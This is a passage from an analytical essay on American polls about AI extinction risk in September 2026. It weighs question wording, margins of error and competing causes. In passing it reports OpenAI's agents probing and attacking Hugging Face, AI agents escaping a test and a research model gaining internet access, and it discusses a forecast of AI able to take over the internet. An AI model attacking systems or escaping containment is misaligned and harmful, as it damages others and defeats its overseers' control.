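Newport's objection contradicts Amodei less than it seems to. Amodei said only that a swarm able to take over the internet might exist within a year, not that one existed in September. They disagree about how fast AI is improving, and there is some evidence on that.

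METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026. If that rate continued for another 6 to 12 months, the length would reach 3 to 10 times that level, or between two and seven weeks of full-time work.

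So it would be unwise to dismiss Amodei's forecast just because today's systems fall short of it. But performance on long software tasks is an imperfect guide to whether AI could seize the internet, where defenders would also have AI.

The evidence for his first reason is more mixed. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI is clearly doing more of the work, but progress may not have accelerated at every company.

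### What Americans told pollsters

Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September. Later that month, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey for *The Economist*, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published their poll in October.

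| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Pace of AI development | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Included 1,401 registered voters | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
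| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% say too fast |

Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. News reports rounded the 63% up to two-thirds. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the answers, since someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

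Quinnipiac's 73% is higher partly because it counts anyone concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including the 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster could reasonably say that she is concerned, that the risk is moderate, and that extinction is unlikely.

A survey taken before the warnings shows more clearly why wording matters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If "likely" corresponds to "almost certain" or "significant" in the September poll, the share rose by 10 points, to 37%. If it corresponds to "almost certain" alone, the share fell by 10 points, to 17%. The two polls therefore can't show even whether the share rose or fell.

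Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Coxon and his colleagues had warned mainly about losing control of AI, but the more familiar fear of criminals and hostile governments remained more common.

Support for slowing AI down was strong, but the share who wanted to stop depended on the options each poll offered. Politico's poll, which described AI as already "good enough", found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over full speed probably want something in between, which is roughly what Amodei proposed.

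As far as anyone can tell, they did not trust him or his competitors any more for proposing it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half the people in Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls are accurate, at least about 24% of Americans think the leaders are sincere but have little or no trust in them (50% + 74% − 100%). This is reasonable, because a person can believe that a leader's warning is sincere without trusting that leader to handle the danger.

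### Comparing September with earlier polls

Even when pollsters repeat a question exactly, the margin of error on the change between two polls is larger than the margin on either poll. If the polls are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Two polls with 3-point margins can therefore detect a change only if it is bigger than about 4 points.

The closest comparison for AP-NORC's result is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In Pew's February poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and in AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said it was developing too fast. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points. If Pew's was about 2 points, the 1-point difference is within the combined margin of about 3.5 points.

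The questions were not identical. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, whereas almost everyone in AP-NORC's chose an answer about speed. If Pew had made its unsure group choose, its 63% could only have grown. Many of them would probably have chosen "about right", so leaving them out, which raises the February figure to 75% and makes September's 64% a large fall, probably overstates the change. Either way, these polls give no sign that the warnings made more people think AI was moving too fast.

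YouGov (2026) found similar views in the spring. In early May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. Around the end of the month, on a slightly different question, the shares were 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the national figure must have been lower than 71%. That drop within three weeks illustrates how much small changes in wording and sampling can affect poll results.

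Quinnipiac offers a better test because it repeated a question from March. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac called this "little changed". If each poll had a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, the comparison could have missed a change of up to about 5 points, but a dramatic shift would have shown up.

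YouGov, by contrast, described concern about AI as "rising quickly" in its September poll. It asked how serious AI's risks are, whereas Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. Both results could be right, because someone who reads that AI might kill everyone could decide that its risks are very serious without expecting her daily life to get worse.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period, comparing answers to the same question about extinction since 2023. The share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on it would be about 8 points even if only 300 liberals had answered each time. But ChatGPT spread, Trump returned to office and AI improved enormously during those years,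 so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a single month.

Demand for regulation also has a long history. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe had already found that 82% of Americans thought AI needed careful management. Before the warnings, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed.

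The warnings may have changed people's attention to AI more than their opinions of it. In Jain's early summer poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and most of those who expected extinction did not name it. Repeating that question in September would have been more informative than asking again whether people were concerned.

### Everything else that happened that month

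Suppose concern about extinction did rise in September. The warnings would be one possible cause among several.

| Dates | Events | Polls under way |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 8–12 September | Coxon resigns, colleagues agree, Amodei publishes his essay | |
| 13–16 September | Trump calls the fears a "hoax"; new reports about Hugging Face | Politico |
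| 18–28 September | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training from the 20th | Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC |
| Throughout | Midterm campaign, disputes over data centres, fears about jobs | All five |

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest event to separate from the warnings because it helped cause them. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for writing, so anyone who read his essay learned about the attack. It was also still in the news on 16 September, the day Politico released its poll, when The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

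The effects of the attack and the warnings also can't simply be added together, because one may have strengthened the other. A person who smells smoke and then hears a fire alarm will leave the building, though she might have ignored either alone. Coxon's posts may have spread so widely because people had just heard about AI agents escaping from a test.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI described it in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The pause could have affected the later polls only if people knew about it when they answered, so its dates alone are weak evidence that it did.

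Fears about jobs had been growing well before September. In April 2025, 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in March 2026, 70% did (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). That 14-point rise far exceeds its probable margin of error of 4 to 6 points. In the same March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that people were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

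Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no control over what happened. A pollster would record him as worried about AI, but Anthropic's warnings might have had nothing to do with his worry.

The elections on 3 November complicated matters further, because once a subject becomes part of a campaign, some people answer questions about it according to which side they support. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races, and that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

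Polls suggest that the party gap in opinion on AI widened. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, whereas the gap in YouGov's survey at the end of May was only 5 points. Republicans might have followed Trump when he dismissed the danger, but the two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the change is only suggestive. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll also found a wide party gap on how serious the risks were. Politico's poll found a smaller one, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction.

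Politico's poll might help show whether Trump's "hoax" remark affected his voters' opinions, because he made it on the second of the poll's three days. The pollsters could compare Trump voters who answered on the 13th with those who answered on the 15th. With about 275 of them on each day, a difference would have to exceed roughly 8 points to stand out from sampling error, and people who answer early may differ from those who answer late. Still, this would test the remark's effect better than comparing two polls from different companies.

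Another approach is to compare the United States with Britain, which had no midterm campaign. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. If British and American concern rose by similar amounts on the same questions, American politics would probably not explain the rise. The Hugging Face attack still could, since British people read about it too.

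### Did any rise last into November?

It is unknown whether more people feared for human survival in November than in August. The September polls don't show how opinion changed after the warnings, and a single later question doesn't help much because it didn't cover extinction or the speed of development. On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans to judge the people who run the major AI companies, in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026). The question is similar to Quinnipiac's September question about trust in those leaders, but the wording is different.

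Quinnipiac, Politico and AP-NORC could ask their questions again to find out whether September's levels lasted. If concern about human survival stayed near 73% long after the election, the campaign would be a less likely explanation for it. If concern fell quickly, the September figure may have reflected a few weeks of frightening news.
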